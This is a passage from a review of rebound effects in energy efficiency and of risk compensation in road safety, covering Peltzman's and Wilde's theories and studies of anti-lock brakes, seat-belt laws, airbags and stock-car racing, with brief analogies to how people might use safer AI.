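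Even small differences like these can matter a great deal in policy. In 2018 the Trump administration justified weakening fuel economy standards with an analysis that attributed more than 12,000 additional road deaths to the existing ones. *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (Gillingham, 2020) finds that the largest contributor to that number was the assumed rebound, which officials had doubled from 10 percent in the previous analysis to 20 percent. A larger rebound means more driving, and so more predicted crashes.

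### Whole economies

Rebounds across a whole economy seem to be much larger. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may offset more than half of the savings expected from better efficiency.

Of these studies, 21 used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate an economy. The modeller starts with accounts of what each industry and household buys and sells, then adds equations for how they respond to prices. The modeller runs the model once with efficiency unchanged and once with energy, say, 5 percent more productive, letting prices, wages and trade adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The rebound is the share of the expected energy saving that is lost after these adjustments. The average across the 21 studies was 58 percent and the median 55 percent.

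Simulations can compare an economy with and without an efficiency improvement, which historical data cannot do, but their results depend heavily on assumptions. Two simulations, one of the United Kingdom and one of Scotland, raised efficiency by 5 percent in every production sector. The rebound was about 30 percent in the British simulation and more than 130 percent in the Scottish one, largely because Scotland can sell so much extra electricity to England and Wales. In the British model, the rebound for electricity was 21 percent if the supply of labour was fixed and 47 percent if it could grow. The models are especially sensitive to how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs, and Brockway and colleagues found only a weak link between the values modellers choose and the available measurements.

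Nearly all the simulations also assume that efficiency improvements cost nothing, which tends to raise the estimated rebound. But they assume that the new technology improves only energy use, which tends to lower it.

The size of the rebound can also depend on which harm the modeller counts. In a simulation of more efficient households in Scandinavia, rebound cancelled about 40 percent of the energy saving but more than 100 percent of the carbon saving. The electricity the households saved had caused few emissions, so the activities that grew in its place could easily emit more.

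The other 12 studies in the review used various methods, most of them based on historical data, and their rebound estimates averaged 71 percent. One of these estimates, by Saunders, put the rebound in Sweden between 1850 and 2000 at 50 to 60 percent with energy prices held fixed, well below what the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate requires. Terry Barker and colleagues modelled the efficiency policies that the International Energy Agency had described in 2006 and estimated a worldwide rebound of 52 percent by 2030. Brockway and colleagues give this study particular weight because it deals with actual policies and estimates many of its relationships from data.

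Some studies estimate rebound with growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the part due to more inputs and the part due to better technology. Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 110 while the energy it needs per unit of output falls from 1 to 0.9. It then needs 99 units of energy instead of 110, a saving of 11. If better technology caused half of the growth, it accounts for 5 units of output and the 4.5 units of energy used to produce them. The rebound is 4.5 divided by 11, or 41 percent. Brockway and colleagues think this method almost certainly gives figures that are too low, since it leaves out every kind of rebound except growth. But it also counts growth from the many inventions that have nothing to do with saving energy, which pushes the figures up.

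An earlier study led by Brockway shows how much the method matters. It applied two methods to the same countries over the same years. The first was growth accounting, and the second fitted a production function to the data and derived the rebound from that function.

| Country, 1980–2010 | Production function | Growth accounting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 54% |
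| China | 208% | 77% |

Both methods produced the highest rebound estimate for China, which fits the idea that rebound is larger in economies that use a lot of energy to make exports. Only one of the two estimates implies that efficiency gains in China backfired. The uncertainty ranges for the production-function estimates for Britain and China had no upper limit.

The most interesting high estimate comes from Bruns, Moneta and Stern, who used monthly and quarterly American data from 1973 to 2016. They predicted energy use, output and energy prices from the past values of all three, then used a statistical technique to separate the movements they had not predicted into independent sources. One source changed energy use without changing output or prices at the same time, and they interpreted it as a change in efficiency. Within four years of such a change, energy use was back to where it would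 have been anyway, a rebound of about 100 percent.

Brockway and colleagues call this approach promising because it needs few assumptions about how the economy works. Its weakness is that it treats any surprise fall in energy use as an efficiency gain if output and prices don't change. Such a fall could come from a better motor, but it could also come from something temporary, such as a conservation campaign that people soon forget. Energy use would then recover by itself, and the method would record a full rebound even though nobody had responded to better efficiency.

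### The dispute over backfire

Gillingham and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and found little support for backfire. They expect the total rebound to stay below 60 percent in most cases, based on about 30 percent from households in the long run, 25 percent from lower energy prices and 5 percent from growth.

The two reviews' findings are closer than their tone suggests. The average rebound in the simulations Brockway and colleagues reviewed is just under the 60 percent limit. Their main claim is that rebound may cancel more than half of the saving, which still leaves efficiency reducing energy use. The reviews disagree mainly about estimates near or above 100 percent, and about how much anyone can learn from the history of a whole economy.

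The size of a rebound depends partly on the channel that produces it. The evidence is best for household behaviour. In a review by Gillingham and colleagues, direct rebounds for driving and household electricity mostly fall between 5 and 25 percent, and including other purchases brings the household total to between 20 and 40 percent. Lower energy prices can add a good deal, but they cannot cause backfire by themselves, because the price stays down only as long as people use less energy than they otherwise would. Any backfire would have to come mostly from growth and innovation. Gillingham and colleagues think this channel is probably small, since energy tends to be used alongside machines and labour and cannot easily replace them, but they say little is known about efficiency gains that lead to further inventions. Jevons's examples, the steam engine and the hot blast, were gains of this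 kind.

The source of the efficiency gain also matters. Modellers set the gain themselves, but in historical data firms and households become more efficient for reasons that also affect their energy use, such as high fuel prices or wanting a new machine anyway. The Bern trial came close to avoiding this problem because the organisers chose the washer and the date, but nobody can assign efficiency gains to national economies in that way.

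The hardest problem, already present in Jevons's figures for Scottish iron, is that nobody can observe what would have happened if efficiency had stood still and everything else had gone on as before. Gillingham and colleagues criticise two historical studies that found backfire, one by Saunders and one by Tsao and colleagues, because such data cannot separate the effect of efficiency from that of ordinary economic growth. They also make the much weaker point that neither study appeared in an economics journal. But if historical data cannot show that backfire happened, they cannot show that the total rebound was below 60 percent either, and the 5 percent that Gillingham and colleagues allow for growth is, by their own account, a subjective judgement.

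An economy-wide rebound of about 50% seems a reasonable central guess for efficiency improvements that cost little, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Backfire looks plausible for particular industries and for inventions that create new uses, but the case that it normally happens is weak.

### Lighting and the limits of demand

British lighting is often cited as an example of backfire because its energy use per person rose sixfold over two centuries, or just under 1 percent a year. If the rebound had been exactly 100 percent, other causes, such as higher incomes, would have to explain the whole rise. They could plausibly do so because the annual rate is modest, so the history is compatible with backfire and also with a rebound of 100 percent or somewhat less.

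Lighting better illustrates how the response depends on unmet demand. When light came from candles, a more efficient source let people read after dark or light a second room. A household that already lights every room it uses has little reason to use more light when its bulbs become more efficient.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a household would use 100 units of light if light were free, and 10 fewer for each unit of energy needed to produce a unit of light. The price of energy stays the same.

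| Energy per unit of light | Light used | Total energy used | Demand elasticity (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0.11 |

The first improvement, from 8 to 5, backfires and sharply increases energy use. The next, from 5 to 2, saves only enough energy to undo that increase, so a household whose lamps have become four times as efficient has saved nothing. After that, nearly every improvement produces a real saving. The turning point, where improvements begin to save energy, comes when the household uses half the light it would want if light were free. Real demand curves have other shapes, which move the turning point, but efficiency gains will eventually save energy in any service that people can get enough of.

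The point at which people will have enough of a service is hard to predict. Few people in 1800 could have imagined floodlit stadiums or streets lit until morning, and any estimate of the most light a person could use would probably have been far too low. New uses and higher incomes raise the limit, so use of a service that seemed close to saturation can start growing again.

The evidence for saturation is suggestive but uneven. Davis and colleagues expect cheaper cooling to increase use most in households that can afford to run an air conditioner only on the hottest days, and to have little effect in those rich enough to stay comfortable all the time. By the same logic, rebounds should be larger in poor countries. But the studies Gillingham and colleagues collected from low- and middle-income countries mostly found short-run elasticities between −0.10 and −0.40, about the same as in rich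 countries. Many of these studies rely on low-quality data, so whether rebounds are larger in poor countries remains uncertain.

The same arithmetic applies when an activity becomes safer instead of cheaper. If hazard per use replaces energy per unit of light, the table shows total risk rising while people still want much more of the activity than they dare to do, then falling once they have nearly all they want. Whether safer AI would raise total risk therefore depends heavily on how much more capability and use people would want if safety were no concern.

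If responses to safer AI built up as slowly as drivers' responses to cheaper travel did in Small and Van Dender's study, a study of the first year would find only about a fifth of the eventual offset. Counting more channels also usually raises the estimated rebound, but not always. In one simulation where German industry became more efficient, the rebound was smaller for the world than for Germany, because German exporters took business from producers abroad, who then used less energy.

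## Why protected people may take more risks: Peltzman and Wilde

Five years before Khazzoom pointed out that efficient appliances are cheaper to run, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman made much the same argument about cars. He argued that protected drivers would drive faster because they were less likely to die in a crash, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

Others had noticed the effect earlier. Gibson and Crooks, quoted in Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote in 1938 that drivers soon learn how quickly better brakes stop a car and then keep only the same relative margin as before. In 1949 Smeed agreed that better roads would nearly always lead to some faster driving, but saw no reason why this should exactly cancel the benefit. According to Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), Lave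 and Weber first set out the economic version in 1970, and Peltzman developed it more fully.

### The price of driving intensity

Peltzman's driver trades safety against "driving intensity", his term for speed, thrills and anything else a driver gains by taking more risk. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* lists fast starts, rolling through stop signs and talking on the phone as examples. The economist Orr later added driving in bad weather, driving tired or drunk, and being more willing to let teenagers drive. All of these save time or give pleasure, but they raise the chance of an accident. The driver increases intensity until any more would not be worth the extra danger.

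In a simple version of the model, the size of a driver's response to added protection depends on how quickly extra driving intensity loses its value to her. Let *I* be driving intensity and *S* the level of protection, so that her risk of death is *I*/*S*. If she counts each unit of risk as a loss of *L*, one more unit of intensity adds a loss of *L*/*S*. Doubling the protection halves that added loss, so she drives more intensely until the value of one more unit has also halved.

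| Value of one more unit of intensity varies as | Intensity after protection doubles | Driver's risk of death | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I*² | 1.41 times as high | down 29% | 41% |
| 1/*I* | 2 times as high | unchanged | 100% |
| 1/√*I* | 4 times as high | doubled | 300% |

A commuter in heavy traffic is probably closest to the first row, because she soon runs out of ways to use extra speed. The theory implies that intensity will rise, but it doesn't determine which row describes real drivers.

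LibreTexts works through a case like the second row. The driver starts with a 50 percent accident risk, a figure chosen to be easy to see on a graph. When the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer expects the risk to fall to 25 percent, but the driver doubles her intensity and the risk stays at 50. Extra intensity now adds less risk than before, so she accepts more total risk to drive more intensely. But the safer car also leaves her better off, and she takes part of that gain as safety. These two effects cancel exactly because the example uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for her preferences, which fixes the result in advance, as it did in Saunders's growth model.

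Drivers can be better off even if their riskier driving fully offsets a safety gain. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson recalls arguing at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results that faster driving is a benefit because it saves time. By Henderson's account, Peltzman was only asking whether the law had achieved its goal of reducing deaths and injuries.

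Evans doubts that drivers make such calculations at all. People amble to their cars after work, so he finds it implausible that once inside they weigh saving a few seconds against a slightly higher chance of death. He also finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45.

Defenders of the theory often answer with a thought experiment from the economist Armen Alchian, who suggested mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart. Drivers would surely tailgate less. Evans accepts a similar example, a car packed with dynamite, but thinks drivers would change their behavior only because death had become a real possibility. In ordinary driving, he argues, death is too unlikely and abstract for a seat belt to change how people behave. The spear example shows that people respond to a huge change in danger, but not how they respond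 to the much smaller changes that safety rules make.

### Peltzman's study of American cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth.

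Peltzman tested this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), using accident data from 1947 to 1972. He fitted an equation to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to alcohol, the number of young people, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used it to project how many people would have died in the later years without the new rules, and compared that number with actual deaths. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant looked for a benefit from the regulation and couldn't find one.

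Peltzman's comparison over time implied a shift in who was dying that the total did not reveal: the rules had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died. It also implied that there had been more nonfatal accidents. His cross-sectional data, which compare places instead of years, did not show this pattern.

Peltzman was more confident that regulation had not affected the highway death rate than he was about why. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as putting forward that result "most confidently". The summary of Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, calls the evidence on drivers' behaviour only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". He also said regulation might achieve little because people wanted safer cars and would have bought some of the protection without a law. To that extent, the rules could have had no effect even if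 nobody drove more dangerously.

In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (1984), Graham and Garber wrote that, according to many researchers, the standards had failed to save lives. But this finding depended on a projected trend, and an error of about 3 percent a year in that projection from 1966 to 1972 would have been enough to hide the whole expected benefit.

H. C. Joksch attacked the projection in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also contains a reply by Peltzman. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that some of the variables moved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. He also found that the time-series and cross-sectional results disagreed about important factors, and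 that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman counted the deaths outside cars that seemed to cancel the lives saved inside them. The count included motorcyclists, whose deaths can rise simply because more people ride motorcycles. Robertson adjusted the model for the types of vehicles involved and removed proxy measures he considered distorting. He then found that regulation had reduced deaths.

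Later economists kept the basic approach and improved the data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added car weight, trucks' share of traffic, and the shares of driving on rural roads and on limited-access highways. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Garbacz's later studies of seat belts found signs of one, so even the same economist's results varied with the data.

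Henderson points out that Peltzman's theory never required a complete offset. This is a good defence of the theory, but it does little to support the 1975 estimate of an offset close to 100 percent. The reanalyses make an estimate that high hard to believe.

### Harm to people outside the car

In the simple model above, the driver's risk is *I*/*S*, but a pedestrian's risk depends on *I* alone, because a padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians. More intense driving therefore makes pedestrians less safe. In the first row of the table, the driver's risk falls by 29 percent while the pedestrian's rises by 41 percent.

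The effect on total deaths depends on what share of the victims are unprotected. According to LibreTexts, about a fifth of the people who died on American roads in 2018 (7,354 of 36,650) were non-motorists. Suppose that 80 of every 100 deaths are inside cars and 20 outside. If protection doubled and nobody drove differently, deaths would fall from 100 to 60. If drivers responded as in the first row, about 57 people would die inside cars and 28 outside, for a total of 85. The offset is 62 percent for everyone, compared with 41 percent for drivers alone. If half of the original deaths were outside cars, the total would rise to 106, even though drivers would be safer.

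Drivers have little reason to consider this externality. A safeguard that protects only the users of an AI system could likewise increase the risk to third parties, because people might use the system more while each use remained just as dangerous to others.

Studies of seat belt laws have found the pattern that Peltzman described. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin estimated the effects of Britain's 1983 law making belts compulsory. Casualties fell by an estimated 23 percent among car drivers, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Crandall and Graham's model also showed some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved in cars. The shift of harm to bystanders may therefore be real, but its size is uncertain.

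### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the "target level of risk" in the population, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in exchange for the benefits of risky behaviour.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes Wilde's comparison of the process to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to take. If the perceived risk is lower, they speed up or drive more, and if it is higher, they take more care. Their combined actions produce the year's accidents, which after a delay affect how dangerous driving seems. Opening a window cools a heated house only until the thermostat responds, and in this model a safety measure likewise reduces accidents only temporarily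 unless it also lowers the risk drivers are willing to take.

Suppose a country's target corresponds to 10 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, and new brakes would cut the rate to 8 if drivers changed nothing. If drivers close half the remaining gap to the target each year, the rate rises to 9, then 9.5, then 9.75, and eventually almost all of the improvement is lost. Peltzman's theory has no target, so the rate could settle at 8.5, at 10 or even at 11, depending on what drivers gain from speed.

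Wilde also expects people to compensate across activities. He imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly but otherwise identical. He predicts that smokers would smoke twice as many, fewer people would quit and more would start, so smoking deaths would rise. People would then give up other unhealthy habits, and the overall death rate from lifestyle would stay about the same.

If Wilde is right, better cars and roads cannot make people safer for long. Lasting improvement requires changing people's motivation, for example by rewarding them for avoiding accidents. He cites a review by McAfee and Winn in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved workplace safety, at least in the short term. That result doesn't favour his theory over Peltzman's, because the drivers in Peltzman's theory would also respond to a bonus for avoiding accidents.

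### Why homeostasis is hard to refute

Wilde's best-known evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, gives his explanation that drivers were more cautious until they found the danger was lower than they had thought. This is probably correct, but it doesn't require drivers to have a target level of risk. Once they had got used to the new side, the roads were about as dangerous as before, so Peltzman's theory also predicts that they would go back to their old habits.

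Wilde also points out that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, while accidents per head showed no downward trend once he allowed for periods of high unemployment. But American road deaths per head fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1987. It is also somewhat unclear which rate is supposed to stay constant, because Wilde applies the theory both to accidents per hour on the road and to accidents per head. If people spend more time driving, the two rates cannot both stay the same.

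The greatest difficulty is the target level of risk. Rune Elvik complains that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set it or how researchers could measure it. If deaths fall and stay low, a supporter can say that the target must have fallen. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde explains year-to-year changes in deaths per head in seven countries this way, arguing that the state of the economy changes how much risk people accept. He includes the amount of driving in that risk, so even a recession that only keeps people at home counts as a fall in the target. The theory also allows a lasting gap between actual and target risk if people consistently misjudge the danger, so supporters can use one explanation or the other to fit it to almost any accident record.

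Drivers may also be unable to detect the changes in risk that the feedback loop requires them to respond to. In a town of 50,000 people, a fall from 10 to 8 deaths per 100,000 means a fall from five deaths a year to four. Chance alone typically moves such a number by about two in either direction, so residents could hardly notice the improvement from the death count. Drivers could learn more from near misses and minor crashes, which are more frequent, but these do not necessarily rise and fall with deaths.

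Evans considers the theory refuted. He collected 24 comparisons of the safety change engineers expected with the change that followed, and in most of them the expected change was not fully offset. He also notes that American deaths per unit of distance were more than 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988, and he thinks a difference would remain under any reasonable conversion to deaths per unit of time. His other argument, that some roads and junctions are far more dangerous than others, is weaker because Wilde's claim is about risk averaged over time. Evans calls the theory a "moving nebulous target" and says its supporters reinterpreted it whenever the data contradicted it.

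The two theories predict different things if researchers can establish separately whether the target has changed.

| Lasting result of a safety measure | Peltzman | Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls, but by less than engineers expected | Fits | Fits only if the target fell |
| Risk returns to its old level | Fits | Fits |
| Risk rises above its old level | Fits | Fits only if the target rose |
| People become more careful, so risk falls by more than expected | Does not fit | Fits only if the target fell |

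A full offset, the result people most often cite in support of Wilde, therefore cannot distinguish between the theories, but a lasting partial offset could. To test for one, researchers would first need to measure how much risk people accept, then introduce the safety measure at a time chosen independently of people's wishes. They would also need to wait long enough for habits to settle and check whether people had moved the risk to another activity.

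These requirements are hard to meet in a laboratory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. report a simulator study in which some driving behaviours overcompensated for a change in risk, which they count as support for Wilde. But a simulated crash can't injure the driver, and overcompensation in some behaviours does not show that total risk returned to a target.

Peltzman's theory is also flexible, since it allows an offset of any size. Its clearest prediction is that protection will not make people drive more cautiously. Evans thinks compulsory seat belts may have made drivers more cautious, though he considers the evidence weak.

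### When people are likely to compensate

Neither theory helps much in predicting which safety measures people will respond to. The four conditions in Hedlund's 2000 review are a better guide: people must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a reason to change their behavior, and they must be free to change it.

Evans knew of no case in which a safety change that road users could not see had produced a measurable response. Even a visible measure can affect people differently, so the conditions cannot be used to make a numerical forecast. A cyclist knows she is wearing a helmet, for example, but she may not feel safer in it. A driver who is late for work can use better brakes to drive faster, while someone who already drives at the speed she likes gains nothing by speeding up. Vrolix explains that most drivers are free to respond because the police do not enforce most traffic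 laws rigorously.

Elvik adds that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Lund and O'Neill explain this by feedback. Drivers can feel when a car handles better, but they don't notice an airbag until they crash. A crash is also expensive and unpleasant even for someone who isn't hurt, so protection against injury removes only part of the reason to be careful. Evans similarly argues that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the connection between speed and death.

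By these standards, most of the devices in Peltzman's study were unlikely to change how people drove. Seat belts, padded panels and stronger windscreens reduce injuries without making a crash less likely, and drivers cannot feel how a steering column will behave until they crash. Dual brakes help prevent crashes, but mainly when part of the braking system fails, so they make little difference to an ordinary journey. A nearly complete offset from such devices would be surprising, which is another reason to prefer the smaller estimates from the later studies.

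## What studies of roads, racing, medicine and sport found

Most researchers who have looked for risk compensation either found that it offset part of a safety gain or could not detect it. A few have reported a full offset, but usually with too little data to distinguish it from a small one. The most useful studies are those in which a researcher assigned the protection or a government required it, so users did not choose it themselves.

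### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. They perform very well on test tracks, and drivers can feel the difference, which makes them well suited to testing for risk compensation. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

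The two groups had about the same number of crashes for the driving they did. Random assignment makes this result hard to dismiss, because cautious drivers could not choose the better brakes. But equal crash rates do not necessarily mean equal harm. Evans noted in a 1998 review, *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, that the groups had different types of crashes. The crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent, so he read the experiment as showing a net reduction in harm. Wilde, however, reported that crashes were equally severe in both groups, which would mean the brakes' safety benefit was fully offset.

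The experiment may also have been too small to be conclusive. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting the brakes to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Even with 350 crashes in each group, chance alone would typically make the groups differ by 7 or 8 percent. The experiment could therefore have found no difference even if drivers had kept half the expected benefit.

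Evans also compared seven General Motors models that lacked anti-lock brakes in the 1991 model year but had them as standard in 1992. In Texas, 15.7 percent of the newer cars' crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 20 percent for the older versions. Other 1992 models also had a smaller share of their crashes on wet roads than their 1991 versions, so the brakes explained only part of the gap. After correcting for this, Evans estimated that the brakes cut the risk of crashing on wet roads, relative to dry ones, by 18 percent in Texas and by 10 percent across five states.

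| Type of crash, five states | Change with anti-lock brakes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road, relative to a dry one | −10% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, relative to other crashes | −22% | 11 |
| Rolling over, relative to other crashes | +39% | 16 |
| Running into the car ahead on a wet road | −32% | 8 |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | +30% | 14 |

If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads and the brakes make no difference on dry ones, they prevent about 2 percent of crashes overall. That is disappointing for a technology that does so well in tests, but some of the shortfall would occur even if nobody drove differently. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. Evans also suggests that a driver who can still steer may miss a tree, leave the road at high speed and roll over, whereas a skidding car would have hit the tree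 and stopped.

Other researchers found that General Motors cars with antilock brakes were in significantly fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but that their own occupants were more likely to die. This is the reverse of the pattern Peltzman described. Harless and Hoffer set out to explain the finding in *The antilock braking system anomaly*. The anomaly had weakened considerably in data for 1996 to 1998. It should have grown if owners had been gradually learning to take more risks with better brakes.

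The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted that cars with anti-lock brakes had so many extra single-vehicle crashes that these almost cancelled the brakes' advantage. Some researchers suspected that people were driving these cars faster. On real roads, however, NHTSA found that drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers. It did find the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so its measurements were sensitive enough to detect at least some differences.

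Test-track studies had found higher speeds with anti-lock brakes, and there is some evidence of compensation in traffic too. Evans describes a Norwegian study of 213 taxis in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely. In Oregon, owners of the General Motors cars with anti-lock brakes had 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to other driving convictions, than owners of the older versions. Evans warns that newer cars may attract different drivers and that some of the convictions may have involved a different car. He also asked several hundred people, mostly at his talks, whether anti-lock brakes had changed their driving. Many said they sometimes drove faster, and nobody was confident of ever driving slower. Average speed therefore likely increased somewhat, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from these answers.

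Drivers probably use some of their extra braking power to save time, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of the missing safety benefit to this, because many of the changes in crashes have a mechanical explanation.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts are a cleaner test because they can affect people outside cars only by changing how drivers behave. Cohen and Einav looked for such an effect in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from every American state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them made belts compulsory.

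Comparing places with high and low seat belt use is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav showed how much this matters by estimating the relationship between belt use and deaths in three ways. The figures below are the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1 percent.

| Comparison | Deaths inside vehicles | Deaths outside them |
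|---|---|---|
| Between states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Within each state over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Using only changes in belt use that the laws caused | −0.13 | −0.04 |

The first row seems to show a strong Peltzman effect, but it also implies that wearing a seat belt makes a person more likely to die. Both signs reversed once Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states. The last row is the most reliable because it leaves out people who started wearing belts in response to danger. In that row, deaths inside vehicles fell clearly, and deaths outside them showed no statistically significant change. Cohen and Einav also found no significant change in the number of accidents, for which they had data from 17 states over six years.

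The study's estimate for people outside the vehicle is not statistically significant, but it does not rule out a real offset. About 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. At the central estimate, a 1 percent rise in belt use saves about 47 occupants a year. At the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for people outside, the same rise kills about 10 of them, which would cancel about a fifth of the benefit.

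One result did point towards compensation. In one version of the analysis, deaths outside vehicles were almost 9 percent higher after states passed laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav could not explain the increase, and it disappeared when they measured changes in the death rate in absolute instead of percentage terms. If the increase was real, it again offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside vehicles, because the same laws cut the much larger number of deaths there by 6 percent.

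Riskier driving might also have killed some of the people in cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole difference, it would have cancelled between 46 and 73 percent of the benefit. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the difference to the government's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, whereas they used roadside observations. Driving reckless enough to cancel half the benefit would probably also have killed noticeably more pedestrians.

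Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis, obtained nearly identical results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9 percent, and deaths outside vehicles mostly did not change. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed that deaths outside vehicles rose after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Risk compensation may therefore exist in some large states, but the evidence that seat-belt laws save lives overall is much stronger.

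### Airbags and the people who buy them

State totals cannot show which drivers have a safer car, so Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State. The study ran from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were still becoming common. In that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

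Winston and colleagues studied airbags and antilock brakes by modelling drivers' choice of car and their chance of an accident together, because the same traits can affect both. To separate the two, they used insurance discounts and drivers' previous experience with the devices, which should influence what people buy without directly affecting how often they crash. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they concluded that drivers were trading the extra safety for faster trips.

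The data include too few injuries to support that conclusion. The sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with possible injuries and 16 with evident injuries or worse. Winston and colleagues grouped possible injuries with property damage, so only 16 accidents counted as injuries in their estimates. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 69 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase, so the data are compatible with either no offset or backfire.

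Even the central estimate of the offset depends on the benefit engineers had predicted. Winston and colleagues compare their 20 percent with an official prediction of up to 40 percent, which implies that drivers gave up half the benefit. Elsewhere they report that the official estimate was up to 40 percent for deaths but 20 percent for injuries, and the offset is zero if the injury figure is used.

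The study did not measure speed, so the faster trips are an inference from the missing safety benefit. Airbags do not prevent collisions, so if they made drivers more reckless, collisions should have increased. The airbag estimate suggests fewer collisions, although it too is very imprecise.

Earlier research found that injury claims rose after car makers introduced airbags. In *Testing offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers*, Harless and Hoffer pointed out that airbags could have made drivers riskier, or risky drivers could have chosen cars with airbags. They used drivers' earlier records to help tell these explanations apart. They also questioned whether the rise came from including rental cars.

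### Stock-car racing

Racing avoids several of these problems. Everyone drives the same track for a similar distance, officials see every crash, and a new rule gives all the drivers the same protection at once. Racing also rewards risk-taking much more than a trip to work does.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Econlib quotes them as finding that the device "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury", while accidents per race increased.

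People often cite this as a strong case of compensation, and it is one for accidents, which rose after the restraint was introduced even though the device does nothing to cause crashes. The offset was small for injuries to drivers. If the restraint cut serious injuries per accident by 90 percent and accidents then rose by 20 percent, serious injuries would still fall by 88 percent, an offset of about 2 percent. People the restraint does not protect, such as pit crew members, would face 20 percent more accidents with no benefit.

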